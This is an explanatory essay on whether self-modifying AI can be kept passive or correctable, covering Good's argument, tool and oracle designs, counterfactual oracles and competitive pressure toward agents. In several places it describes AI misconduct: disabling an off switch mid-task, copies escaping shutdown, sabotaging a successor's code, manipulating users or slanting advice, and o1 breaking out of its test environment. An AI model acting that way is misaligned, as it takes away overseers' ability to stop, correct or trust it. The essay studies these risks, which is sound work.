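# Can a self-modifying AI system be constrained to passive or limited behaviour?

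## Three questions about limiting a system that can change itself

A self-modifying AI system changes, or causes a change to, its own code, trained parameters, goals or the software around it. Building a successor also counts. Recursive self-improvement is the process in which an AI system builds a more capable system, which then does the same. It is "full" when the loop needs no human step. For decades this was a subject for speculative essays. By November 2026, the large AI companies had begun to pursue it, and the game theorist Vincent Conitzer's *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) had named four startups working on it.

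A system that can change itself is hard to limit because a rule that binds this month's version may not bind next month's. Whether limits can work anyway involves three separate questions. Will the system act only when somebody directs it to? Would it resist if people tried to stop or correct it? Can people limit the self-improvement itself? The answers can differ, but the questions are easy to confuse because the system most people picture acts unasked, resists correction and rebuilds itself.

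### What there is to change

Most AI agents of 2026 have two main parts, a model and the ordinary software around it. The model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that training has adjusted until the model produces useful text or actions. The surrounding software, called the scaffold or harness, contains the standing instructions, the memory, the tools and the control logic that determines when to call the model and what to do with its output. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts research on self-improvement by which part changes. Changes to the scaffold are usually quicker to make and easier to undo than changes to the parameters, which last longer.

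Many of the best-known research systems change only the scaffold. *Dalek* (2026) describes several of them. In STOP, from 2024, an "improver" program tries to raise another program's score, and is then given its own code to improve. Average performance rose from round to round with the language model GPT-4 and fell with weaker models. The Darwin Gödel Machine, from 2025, is a coding agent that edits its own source code to produce descendants, tests each one on programming benchmarks, and picks the next parents from an archive. Hyperagents, a later system, can also edit its own editing procedure. The model stays frozen in all of these systems, which probably limits what they can achieve. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that gains from rewriting the scaffold level off at a ceiling set by the model's parameters, so open-ended improvement would require changing the parameters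 or the architecture.

Some systems do change their parameters. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods including STaR, in which a model writes out reasoning for many problems, a filter discards the bad attempts, and the model trains on the rest. In R-Zero, a "challenger" sets problems for a "solver" and both train in alternation, so the practice material changes along with the model. *SIA* (2026) presents a system that updates its scaffold and its parameters together.

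Self-modification does not have to be recursive. Liu and colleagues call whatever proposes, tests, selects and applies the changes the "improver", and they reserve "recursive" for cases where the improver also gets better. A system can keep getting better at its tasks without getting better at improving itself. Work on software agents uses "recursive self-improvement" more loosely. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) notes that the term now covers loops that improve something outside a frozen model. When a recent paper uses the term, it helps to check which part is changing.

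Goals are harder to locate. In theoretical work, the goal is a separate component. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), for instance, distinguishes changing what an agent does from changing how it scores outcomes. Current language-model agents have no separate goal component to edit. Instead, text in the scaffold and tendencies that training left in the parameters together serve as the goal. An edit meant only to improve speed can therefore unintentionally change what the system pursues.

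The remaining question is about successors. An AI system can already build a successor easily. Conitzer, with ordinary customer access, asked one to train as large a language model as it could from scratch. It did so from a single prompt that gave no details, and then, on request, tried a range of improvements, apparently with some success. The resulting model was far less capable than the system that made it. Building a more capable successor without people is harder. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *When AI builds itself* in June 2026 that "we are not there yet," although Claude was by then writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase.

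*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that recursive improvement can happen across a whole research operation of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, without any single program rewriting itself. The "self" being modified can therefore be the whole operation, and restricting one program does little if the improvement happens elsewhere in it.

### Good's argument

The classic reason for expecting such a process to run away comes from the statistician Irving John Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers. The argument in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, takes up a few sentences. Laid out in steps, with one addition, it runs:

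1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Each machine in the series does design a better one.
5. So there follows an "intelligence explosion", which leaves human intelligence far behind.

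Step 4 is an addition to Good's argument, which goes straight from what the machine *could* do to what would "unquestionably" happen. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) supplies the missing condition, that the series follows "if every machine in turn does what it is capable of". This step assumes that neither the machines nor the people around them hold the process back.

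Chalmers uses the word "defeater" for anything that keeps a system from exercising its capacity to create further intelligent systems. A war or an energy shortage could do this, and people could decide against the project or forbid it. The machines could also be disinclined to build successors, because their designers made them so or because they see that successors are not in their interest. Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely kind, but he finds it far from obvious that there will be any. One reply is that a single machine with a strong desire to build greater machines would be enough to overcome these defeaters. Chalmers grants that this may be right if such a machine comes first, but machines that already exist may be able to block it.

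Step 3 has its own weak point, unrelated to restraint. The series keeps climbing only if greater intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligence. If a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats the same issue as a rate of return, *k*, on improvements that a system reinvests in further improvement. The process fizzles if *k* is below one, resembles ordinary economic growth if *k* is slightly above one, and explodes if *k* is well above one. If it fizzles, there is little to hold back, so the case for limits is strongest where returns are high or unknown.

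Good also wrote that the ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. Quotations of the passage often omit that condition. Chalmers and Yudkowsky both stop before it, but Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* includes it. Good did not show in that passage how anyone would meet the condition.

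### A research assistant with an off switch

A concrete case helps from here on. Each time Anthropic releases a model it gives that model some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup. By April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview was reaching about 52-fold, where a skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. (Anthropic cautions that the figures depend heavily on how much slack the starting code leaves, and do not measure speedups in real training.)

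Suppose a laboratory asks its AI research assistant to work on the code that will train the assistant's own successor. The laboratory imposes two limits: a standing instruction to act only on request, and an off switch that lets staff end the assistant's work at any moment. The switch is the older idea. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes Turing's 1951 remark about keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments".

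The assistant is an agent, a system that chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal. Its goal is faster training code. It edits a file, runs the program, times the run and decides what to try next. Its policy is the rule that determines its next action from everything it has observed so far.

Theorists usually describe an agent's goal with a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number. In this example, the number is the speedup. A cautious edit is certain to make the code three times as fast, so it is worth 3. A full rewrite has a 40% chance of making the code ten times as fast and a 60% chance of achieving nothing, which is a speedup of 1. The expected value of an option is the average of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For the rewrite, that is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.6, so an agent that maximises expected utility picks the rewrite. The calculation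 gives no weight to asking first or to keeping the off switch working. For these to count, somebody has to add them to the utility function, build them into the policy, or enforce them from outside.

No one writes a utility function of this sort into a language model. Much of a model's behaviour comes from training by reward, in which the model attempts many tasks, each attempt gets a score, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In code and mathematics, a program can often do the scoring because the answers can be checked. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits this method with much of the recent progress in both fields. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, already expected to train a machine much like a baby, by demonstration and by positive and negative reinforcement.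 Reward directly shapes the policy, which leaves open whether the trained system pursues anything stable enough to be called a goal, and whether that goal is the one the scorers intended. "Utility function" is therefore best read as a way of modelling the system, not as a part inside it.

Where, physically, are the laboratory's limits? The instruction to act only on request is text in the scaffold, possibly in a file that the assistant has permission to edit. Any trained tendency to obey that instruction is in the parameters, and the successor will have different parameters. The switch is outside the assistant, but it stops only the processes it is connected to. Copies or helper programs running on other machines may never receive the shutdown signal, a problem that Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) list in *AGI Safety Literature Review*. The successor will have none of these limits unless a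 person or the assistant adds them.

### How the answers come apart

The first question is whether the system acts only when directed. An assistant asked to speed up training code may stop once the code is fast, or it may go on to rewrite the data-loading code that nobody mentioned. A system that does only what a current request calls for is passive, and designs with that aim include so-called tools and oracles. The second question is whether the system resists correction or shutdown. If a member of staff presses the off switch halfway through a run, the work may end, or the assistant may have arranged for it to restart. Cooperating with correction and shutdown is usually called corrigibility. The third question is whether anyone holds back the system's self-improvement by keeping the faster code from producing a better assistant, which then speeds up the code for the next one.

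Being passive is different from not resisting. An assistant that keeps starting unrequested experiments but halts as soon as anyone objects is far from passive, yet it does not resist. The reverse case is more worrying. Suppose an assistant never starts anything unasked, but while working on the requested speedup, it finds that the program listening for the off switch uses processor time, and it removes that program. The off switch no longer works, even though every action was part of a requested task.

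Making a system passive does not necessarily prevent self-improvement either. In Good's 1962 essay, the explosion begins when people educate the machine, teach it its own construction, and "ask it to design" a larger and more economical one. A laboratory that makes the same request of each new version, perhaps through a short script, will get the whole series from systems that never act on their own initiative.

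Whether a system resists its limits is also a separate question from whether it holds back from improving itself. Yudkowsky recalls the first man-made self-sustaining nuclear reaction, in Chicago in 1942. Rods that absorb neutrons kept the pile of uranium and graphite in check until Enrico Fermi had one of them drawn out in stages. The neutron count then doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down after twenty-eight minutes. Yudkowsky observes that uranium bricks do not push a rod back out, whereas an intelligent agent might work its way around an obstacle. That is true, but the reaction grew without any such resistance because people withdrew the rod. Similarly, the laboratory could drop the rule that a person must approve each new version of the research assistant, perhaps because a competitor had already dropped it. Self-improvement would then be unchecked even if the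 assistant obeyed its off switch every time.

Good remarked in 1962, however, that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself by designing a much better one. An assistant like that would resist its makers by doing poor work on its successor's code, which would slow self-improvement. Good saw this as a difficulty to overcome and proposed letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

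## Passive systems: tools, oracles and agents

A passive system does only what the current request calls for. This is hard to judge because a request can call for a great deal. For example, "make this code as fast as possible" may call for weeks of experiments. Proposals for passive AI therefore set more specific restrictions, such as having the system report rather than act, limiting what it can output, or giving it no goals.

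### Reporting an action instead of taking it

The best-known proposal comes from Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In 2012 he criticised the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's research group, for assuming that any advanced AI would be an agent. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012) reproduces the argument. A "tool" and an agent both begin by calculating which action would maximise some parameter, given the existing data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool summarises the calculation for a user, describing the action, its probable results and other actions that also score well.

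Karnofsky's example is the route planner Google Maps. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can follow or ignore, or the driver can change the settings. Nothing in the program rewards misleading the driver. In an earlier email exchange with the programmer Jaan Tallinn (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), he wrote out such a tool as a short program. It turns the user's request into a utility function, predicts the outcome of every possible action, scores each outcome, and reports the best action. Replacing "report" with "execute" in the last line would turn the program into an agent.

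If the research assistant from the previous section were a tool, it would print "full rewrite, expected speedup 4.6; cautious edit, expected speedup 3" and stop. Staff could then choose the edit if they disliked the rewrite's 60% chance of achieving nothing. An agent would start the rewrite before they could choose.

One objection is that good scoring needs good data, and collecting data is an action. Karnofsky replied that a tool treats its data as fixed and, if more data would help, reports that and leaves people to decide whether to collect it. Karnofsky expected tools to be the normal form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, because most existing software could already run this way.

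### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* divides advanced AI into four kinds. The table is based on two reading-group guides to the book, *Superintelligence 15* and *Superintelligence 16*.

| Kind | What it does | What happens after a task |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Answers questions and does nothing else | Waits for the next question |
| Genie | Carries out a high-level command | Waits for the next command |
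| Sovereign | Acts on its own, possibly towards long-range objectives | Carries on |
| Tool | Anything its designers did not build for goal-directed behaviour | Depends on the design |

These definitions do not all describe the same feature. *Thinking inside the box*, a paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, defines an oracle by its output, as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. Such a system could be a tool, or it could be an agent that can pursue its goal only through its answers. Karnofsky cared about this difference because such an agent, unlike a tool, has a reason to slant its answers.

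An AI can also lack goals without being passive. *Superintelligence 15* imagines an AI that continually reads scientific papers and writes popular science books without waiting for requests. It has no goals in the relevant sense, because it isn't trying to bring about any particular result. A genie, by contrast, pursues a goal, but only while it has a command to carry out.

A self-driving car is closest to a genie. The passenger names a destination, and the car drives there and waits. It makes thousands of steering and braking decisions on the way that the passenger never asked for, so it is passive only if the request is taken to cover them. The same ambiguity about what a request covers blurs the line between genies and sovereigns, which Bostrom considers a fine one. A genie told to "look after my interests from now on" has received a single command but would keep acting on it indefinitely,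 as a sovereign would.

Bostrom also argues that each kind could more or less emulate the others. For example, an oracle could supply blueprints for whatever a genie would have built. The four kinds therefore differ less in what they could achieve than in how often a person gets to decide.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered Karnofsky in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He allowed that a planner of this kind might turn out to be the best design, but disputed that removing the final "execute" step removes most of the danger.

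Karnofsky's short program checks every possible action, which no real planner can do. Even a route planner uses heuristics to skip most routes, and the faster methods return a route that is only close to the best. Harder problems require new methods. According to Yudkowsky, it took 15 years to prove that some position of the Rubik's Cube needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. A tool that could beat results like these would have to do original research and write new code. The plan it reported would then depend on what was easy for its search to invent, as well as on what the user asked for.

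People then have to judge the tool's plan. If someone asks the chess computer Deep Blue why it recommends a pawn move, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions. If a tool proposes a DNA sequence whose protein is meant to cure a cancer, nobody can confirm by reading the sequence that the protein will fold as predicted.

An obvious repair is to make the tool prefer plans that people can understand, but this requires a way to score explanations. Yudkowsky considers three:

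- **The accuracy of the user's beliefs.** A patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, and the tool answers that death is certain and close. The patient despairs and commits suicide, so the forecast was accurate and the disease is gone at no cost.
- **How good the outcome is.** A false explanation then scores well whenever believing it leads people to the outcome that the tool rates highly.
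- **How happy the user is.** The best-scoring answer may be one that persuades the user to take drugs.

Armstrong makes the same point in *Tools versus agents*. An effective plan will probably read like "implement this algorithm, fund that research lab", so people will depend on the summary to learn where the plan leads. The standard for a good summary then plays the role of an agent's utility function. This is a practical problem for language models because developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, which rewards explanations that people find convincing, including some that are wrong.

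Karnofsky replied in the comments with a more detailed proposal. It starts from AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. A program would compute AIXI's plan, print it with a fixed routine that maximises nothing, and use another fixed routine to answer questions about the plan's effects. It would contain no code to carry out the plan. People would inspect the plan, adjust the program and repeat until they trusted the results. Karnofsky argued that experiments like this would teach developers more than trying to prove a design safe before running it.

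Yudkowsky objected that AIXI's predictions combine an enormous number of programs, none of which has to represent the world in terms a person would recognise, so a fixed routine would have nothing readable to print. Even someone who asks what effects a plan will have is asking about the effects they care about. If two plans would both rescue a grandmother from a burning house but only one would save her music collection, a system with no information about the value of music might not mention the difference.

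Karnofsky answered that ordinary software deals with this all the time. Anyone can read the map that Google Maps displays, even though nobody could follow the raw calculations behind it. Yudkowsky pointed to the winning system in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict people's film ratings. The system blended 107 algorithms, and any one of its recommendations was hard to explain. Karnofsky suspected that its makers had good ways of seeing why it recommended what it did, and neither man persuaded the other.

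Their disagreement matters less when an answer is much easier to check than to find. Anyone can test a solution to a Rubik's Cube by turning the cube. The laboratory can test faster training code by running it, without needing to understand how the assistant thought of it. Yudkowsky's objection is strongest for plans that people cannot try out before committing to them.

The human step has some value even when people understand a plan poorly. Armstrong imagines a plan that begins by killing Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude. An agent could start carrying it out, but a tool would gain nothing by proposing it, since people would stop after the first deaths, if not before. For the same reason, however, a tool will tend to propose plans that people do not want to stop until it is too late. Armstrong concludes that a tool is slightly safer than an unrestricted agent. Yudkowsky, commenting on Karnofsky's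 original post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, also did not completely deny a difference in safety, but held that getting the mathematics right is not much easier for a tool.

### Many services in place of one mind

Both sides of this exchange pictured a single system that can plan almost anything. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler argues that very capable AI could instead be a growing collection of services, each of which performs a bounded task. A translation service might be better than any human translator and use extensive knowledge of the world, but its task would still be to translate the text it was given. Separate services would propose designs for a machine, simulate them and compare the results, and people would review the options. Eventually the services would cover nearly every task, including developing new services.

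AI research is made of tasks, so Drexler expects services to automate it too. In the laboratory example, one service might propose changes to the training code, another test them, a third look for errors, and a fourth train the next model. None of these services rewrites itself, but the collection gets better at producing AI because each round starts with better components. Drexler calls this the most direct route to an intelligence explosion. He argues that self-transforming agents have no natural role in it, because by the time anyone could build one, the services could already do what people would want it for.

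Drexler argues that people could guide and monitor this process without slowing the central research loop. Basic research on AI methods could run quickly while people chose applications and checked the systems that would affect the world.

Part of this account has held up well, since Claude does a large share of Anthropic's coding without any single program rewriting itself. But the systems doing this work are general-purpose agents that choose their own steps over long tasks, whereas Drexler expected narrower services to do most of the work.

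Splitting work among separate AI services does not make it harmless. Drexler warns that powerful services could help people build dangerous agents and could strengthen bad actors, and he calls for more study of how to keep a collection of services from behaving like an agent. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later post in which Drexler takes it as given that concerns about agents are important.

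### Advice that people always follow

If the laboratory's staff came to trust the assistant so much that they carried out every recommendation, its reports would affect the world as reliably as an agent's actions. It would still be a tool by Karnofsky's definition and an oracle by Bostrom's, because it only reports.

Human approval offers little protection here. How the assistant selects its advice matters more. Drexler distinguishes advice optimised for results from advice optimised for results *given* that people take the action. In an invented example, Plan A would make the training code ten times as fast but, if described plainly, has only a 30% chance of being approved. Plan B would make the code six times as fast and has a 90% chance. If staff reject a plan, the code's speed stays the same.

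Suppose plan A is worth 10 if adopted and has a 30% chance of approval, plan B is worth 6 and has a 90% chance, and the outcome is worth 1 if the recommended plan is rejected. An adviser scored on what actually happens would rate A at 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7 and B at 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5, so it would recommend B. It would do better still by describing A so attractively that its chance of approval rose to 90%, which gives 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1, whether or not the description is honest. An adviser scored on what each plan would do *if adopted* would rate A at 10 and B at 6, and it could not raise either score by changing anybody's mind.

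Users can safely obey the second kind of adviser, at least as far as manipulation goes, but it can still be wrong about the plan or serve somebody with bad aims. Drexler also concedes that competition may favour systems that produce unhelpfully appealing messages, since customers may choose the adviser they most enjoy listening to.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Forecasts raise the same problem even if nobody asks for advice. If an oracle predicts that a company will do well, investors may buy its shares and more customers may buy its products, which helps make the forecast true. An oracle scored on accuracy would have a reason to prefer such self-fulfilling forecasts.

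The counterfactual oracle design removes this incentive. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it from confinement. Shutting the oracle down before anyone reads its answer would remove any reason to give such an answer. But if the oracle never received a reward, it would have no reason to give a useful answer either.

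Their solution works in four steps:

1. The oracle produces an answer, *o*, about some measurable quantity, *F*.
2. Usually the system then shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and people read the answer afterwards.
3. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone. This is called an erasure.
4. After an erasure, an automatic process waits to learn the true value of *F* and rewards the oracle for accuracy, for example with a score of −(*F* − *o*)².

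The reward is *R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*), where *I* is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, and *S* = −(*F* − *o*)² is the accuracy score. On average, *S* is highest when *o* equals the expected value of *F*. Only erased answers can earn a reward, so the oracle does best by giving the expected value of *F* in a world where nobody reads its answer and the answer therefore cannot influence *F*. The oracle would earn nothing by persuading people to release it, because that works only when somebody reads the answer.

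Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a forecast, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have made 6, publishing a forecast of 6 raises its profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, so the forecast is wrong. A published forecast of 10.5 comes true, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. A system scored on its published forecasts would be pushed towards 10.5. The counterfactual oracle learned to answer 6, and its error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones.

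A counterfactual oracle answers a question about a world slightly different from the real one, which is a drawback of the design but is useful for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that a good forecast of a risk should prove false, since people will act to prevent it. The oracle can still describe the disaster that would follow if nobody heard the warning.

The design has other problems. It works only for questions that an automatic process can score. To ask whether a medical treatment will work, people must test the treatment whenever an erasure happens. Nobody may put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, or the first oracle's answer will take the second one's influence into account. The scoring process must also be impossible to manipulate. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which erasures happen only inside the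 world model that the system uses for planning. The laboratory then doesn't have to discard real answers, but the answers are only as good as that model.

### Removing goals altogether

The counterfactual oracle is still an agent pursuing reward, but it is placed where manipulation does not increase its reward. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues go further and propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without having goals in it. One part would produce theories that could account for the available observations, and the other would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. If asked about the full rewrite of the training code, it might put the chance of a tenfold speedup at 40%. It would not recommend the rewrite, and no outcome would count as a success for it.

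The proposal includes measures to keep such a system from developing goals or influencing the world in subtler ways. One is to give it a fixed training objective that does not depend on interaction with the real world, so that it cannot improve its score by changing the world. Another is to restrict it to counterfactual questions, as in Armstrong and O'Rourke's design. Bengio and colleagues present these measures as ways to reduce the risk that agency will emerge, not to eliminate it.

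A Scientist AI also does not prevent its users from supplying goals. A short program could query it for the probability that each of a thousand actions would achieve a given goal, then carry out the action most likely to succeed. The Scientist AI would still have no goal of its own, but together with the program it would form an agent.

### When the request is for a better AI

Karnofsky thought a tool could take part in self-improvement and remain a tool. A process would improve it for a set number of rounds, or until it reached a chosen level of intelligence, then stop and deliver a new tool. This is coherent, but the stopping rule belongs to the process around the tool. Tallinn had already pointed out in their emails that someone could connect a trivial "master" program that repeatedly asked the tool for improvements to its own code and installed them. Karnofsky agreed that adding one would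 probably be easy, but doubted that a sensible owner would let the system modify itself beyond recognition.

Karnofsky also expected self-improvement to come late. He reasoned that human intelligence took millions of years of trial and error to develop, so a tool might design powerful weapons or cure every disease before it could improve its own general method of prediction. AI systems already speed up training code, though many diseases remain uncured. This counts only partly against his view, because faster code is not a better general method of prediction.

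A genie told to build a better AI would build one and then wait, but the command doesn't require the new system to wait too. A sovereign might build one without being asked. Drexler treats building better AI as a service that can be automated like any other. Bengio and colleagues list research on even smarter AI among the main uses of their Scientist AI, because they consider agents especially dangerous for that work.

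If the laboratory asks a counterfactual oracle to design a successor, the automatic process would have to build and test that successor to score a hidden design. The answer would then affect the world during an erasure, which the oracle's setup is meant to prevent, and would create an AI that no person had reviewed. A safer question is how well an existing design will perform, provided that the laboratory tests that design regardless of the oracle's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe an oracle that can only choose from a fixed list of safe answers. It could, for example, pick the most promising of several research projects, and its reward would depend on how much better that project did than a randomly chosen one that was also funded.

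One proposal allows self-modification. In the comments on *Tools versus agents*, a reader describes a "Math Oracle" that is given axioms and a statement to prove or disprove. It may design and run any programs it likes in a virtual environment, it scores higher the sooner it finds a correct answer, and it returns to its original state after every problem. It has information only about the mathematics, the computing environment and its own source code, so it has little basis for making plans about people. This restriction also makes it less useful. Another reader replied that the system would become more useful with knowledge of physics, and potentially very dangerous with enough knowledge of the earth and its people. Designing a better AI for use in the world would probably require both kinds of knowledge.

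Armstrong points out that one of the easiest ways to achieve almost any ambitious goal is to put a superintelligent AI to work on it. A tool AI that could propose any plan would therefore rank "create an AI with these motivations" near the top for many requests, including some that don't mention AI.

In all these cases, people can check some properties of a proposed successor much more easily than others. They can measure the speed of its code in minutes, but they can't easily check that it will act only on request, because it may act unasked only in situations that nobody thought to test. A tool also won't necessarily propose another tool as its successor. If it is asked for the design that scores highest on some set of tasks, it will report a design for an agent whenever an agent would score higher.

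## Whether passive systems stay passive

Suppose the laboratory's research assistant starts as a tool that only answers questions, and a year later its successor runs overnight experiments that nobody asked for. Staff may have wanted an agent and built one, or training on difficult tasks may have given the assistant habits that nobody intended. Some theorists have argued that any sufficiently competent system ends up pursuing goals. Others have argued that a tool asked for the best plan will find that the best plan is to become an agent.

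A tool that people turned into an agent would have stayed passive if they had left it alone, and a rule against the change could have worked. Passivity is inherently unstable only if systems tend to become active without anyone choosing to make them so.

### Agents as products

Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tool AIs will lose out to agent AIs because agents are more useful and learn better. The "want" in the title is a figure of speech for competitive pressure.

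An AI that acts on its own can be more useful than one that only gives advice or waits for approval. A driver who asks for a route wants to get somewhere, and directions are only a means to that. Having a person approve each step also slows the work down, and the approval takes up a larger share of the time as the AI gets faster. Suppose one round of the laboratory's experiments takes ten hours, nine for the assistant's work and one for a person to approve the next step. Dropping the approval would save 10% of the time. If a better assistant does the same work in 54 minutes, the round takes 1.9 hours, and dropping the approval would save more than half.

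Human review can also lose its value as a check. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Gwern writes that from about 2007 human mistakes, even slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games, and that people now mostly prepare the program's openings.

The products of late 2026 fit this part of the argument. In September, OpenAI launched Dots, which it calls "always-on agents" in *Introducing dots*. Each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and keeps working after the user closes the chat, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*. Parvez (2026), in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*, writes that Dots and Meta's rival product, Muse, can get into a user's email, logins and calendar. OpenAI extended Dots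 to a cheaper subscription in December, which Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, treats as part of that rivalry. OpenAI had held back partly because Dots needed a lot of computing power, according to its chief executive, Sam Altman, who also told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that a limited launch would show how people used them.

In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises that Dots will "find ways to help before you ask". Without being told to watch the price, a Dot may notice that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less and look up the shop's price-match policy. It starts a refund request only after the user approves. In *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, Simo writes that OpenAI moved beyond chat because chat requires people to give specific instructions and know what the AI can do.

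Not everybody wants an AI to act, though. OpenAI used to offer Operator, an agent that clicked and typed on websites, alongside deep research, which analysed and summarised information. OpenAI reported in *Introducing ChatGPT agent* that many requests to Operator were better suited to deep research. It then combined the two into one agent, so even a user who only wants a report can now get it from a system that can act.

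Every step of this route depends on human choices. OpenAI designed Dots to act unprompted, and users connect their own accounts. Gwern expects regulation and fear of disasters to slow the adoption of agents without removing the pressure to adopt them. That pressure could make passive systems rare, but it does not make a particular system less passive than its owner wants.

### Agents as learners

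Gwern's claim about learning is more fundamental, because if passive systems are inherently less capable, anyone who wants a very capable system has to give up passivity.

A learner that chooses its own data can need far less of it. Suppose a program must locate a cutoff between 0 and 1, to within a thousandth, by testing whether points lie above or below it. If the points are random, it needs on the order of 1,000 of them. If it picks each point itself, it can halve the remaining interval every time and finish in about 10. Gwern also cites AlphaGo, which first learned to predict human moves in Go and then went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) also treats action as a primary way of learning, since every action tests the agent's expectations.

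The formal version of the argument is that an agent can do anything a tool can by taking no action except to communicate. The best agent must therefore be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when to hold back. This argument is correct but weak, because it compares only the best possible systems, doesn't establish how large the gap between them is, and doesn't account for the harm a worse agent might do.

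Gwern also uses "action" very broadly, to include a network's choices about which parts of its input to process most and how long to calculate. A translation program can do both and still only translate. A system can even learn by acting and be passive afterwards. AlphaZero learned chess through self-play, but it doesn't start games on its own.

The argument is strongest for work that requires continual learning. A research assistant cannot find out whether an edit speeds up the code unless somebody runs the edited code. Staff could run every test themselves, but that would cause the delay described above. Even if the assistant runs the tests, it only needs to act during a task that somebody has given it.

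### Training for long tasks

Developers now reward models for completing long tasks, which might lead the models to take more initiative than anyone asked them to. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims that AIs "tend to get more driven" as developers train them to be more effective.

Training could make a system persistent even if nobody intended it to. In a long task, something usually goes wrong that the instructions didn't mention, such as a missing file or a broken test. Attempts that find a way around the problem earn the reward and those that give up don't, so training strengthens whatever led the system to look for a workaround.

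The website gives two examples. OpenAI's model o1 broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests, and another OpenAI model thought of a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA for it (a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out). In both cases the model was working on a task and found a method its developers had probably not expected. This is evidence that a model can take initiative in how it does a task, but much weaker evidence that it will set itself new tasks. A system could be relentless during a task and do nothing between tasks. If each training attempt ends when the task does, nothing the system might do afterwards can raise its score.

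The distinction matters less as tasks get longer. An assistant told to "keep our training code fast" has a task that never finishes, and almost anything it does could count as part of the job. A company that sells proactive assistants also has a reason to reward them for acting unprompted, which would make the initiative intended rather than accidental.

Chai and Railton observe that people still set most of the goals of current AI systems, which are free only to form sub-goals and carry out plans. They add that the idea of agency does not require goals to come from outside, since people and other animals revise their own.

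Some agent-like behaviour may not need rewards. Gwern thought the possibility of a tool's internal planning turning into agency was mostly theoretical until GPT-3, a language model trained only to predict text, proved good at imitating agents. The text was written by people, who make plans and pursue them, so a model that predicts what an ambitious person would write next can write an ambitious plan. Somebody still has to connect the model to software that carries the plan out.

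Training is a partly internal route away from passivity, because people choose the tasks and rewards but may not choose the drive that results. A decision to build a passive system could therefore fail without anybody reversing it. A finished model with fixed parameters does not become more driven through use, although its memory and scaffold can change. In a self-improving series, however, each version might train the next on longer tasks, and an unintended habit could grow stronger each time.

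### Can a narrow system become a general agent?

Bostrom has warned that agent-like behaviour could "emerge spontaneously" from powerful search processes. *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* argues that this cannot happen to a specialised system merely because it becomes more intelligent. The argument uses a standard philosophical model in which action requires both beliefs and desires. On this view, greater intelligence can improve a system's beliefs, but it doesn't give the system desires.

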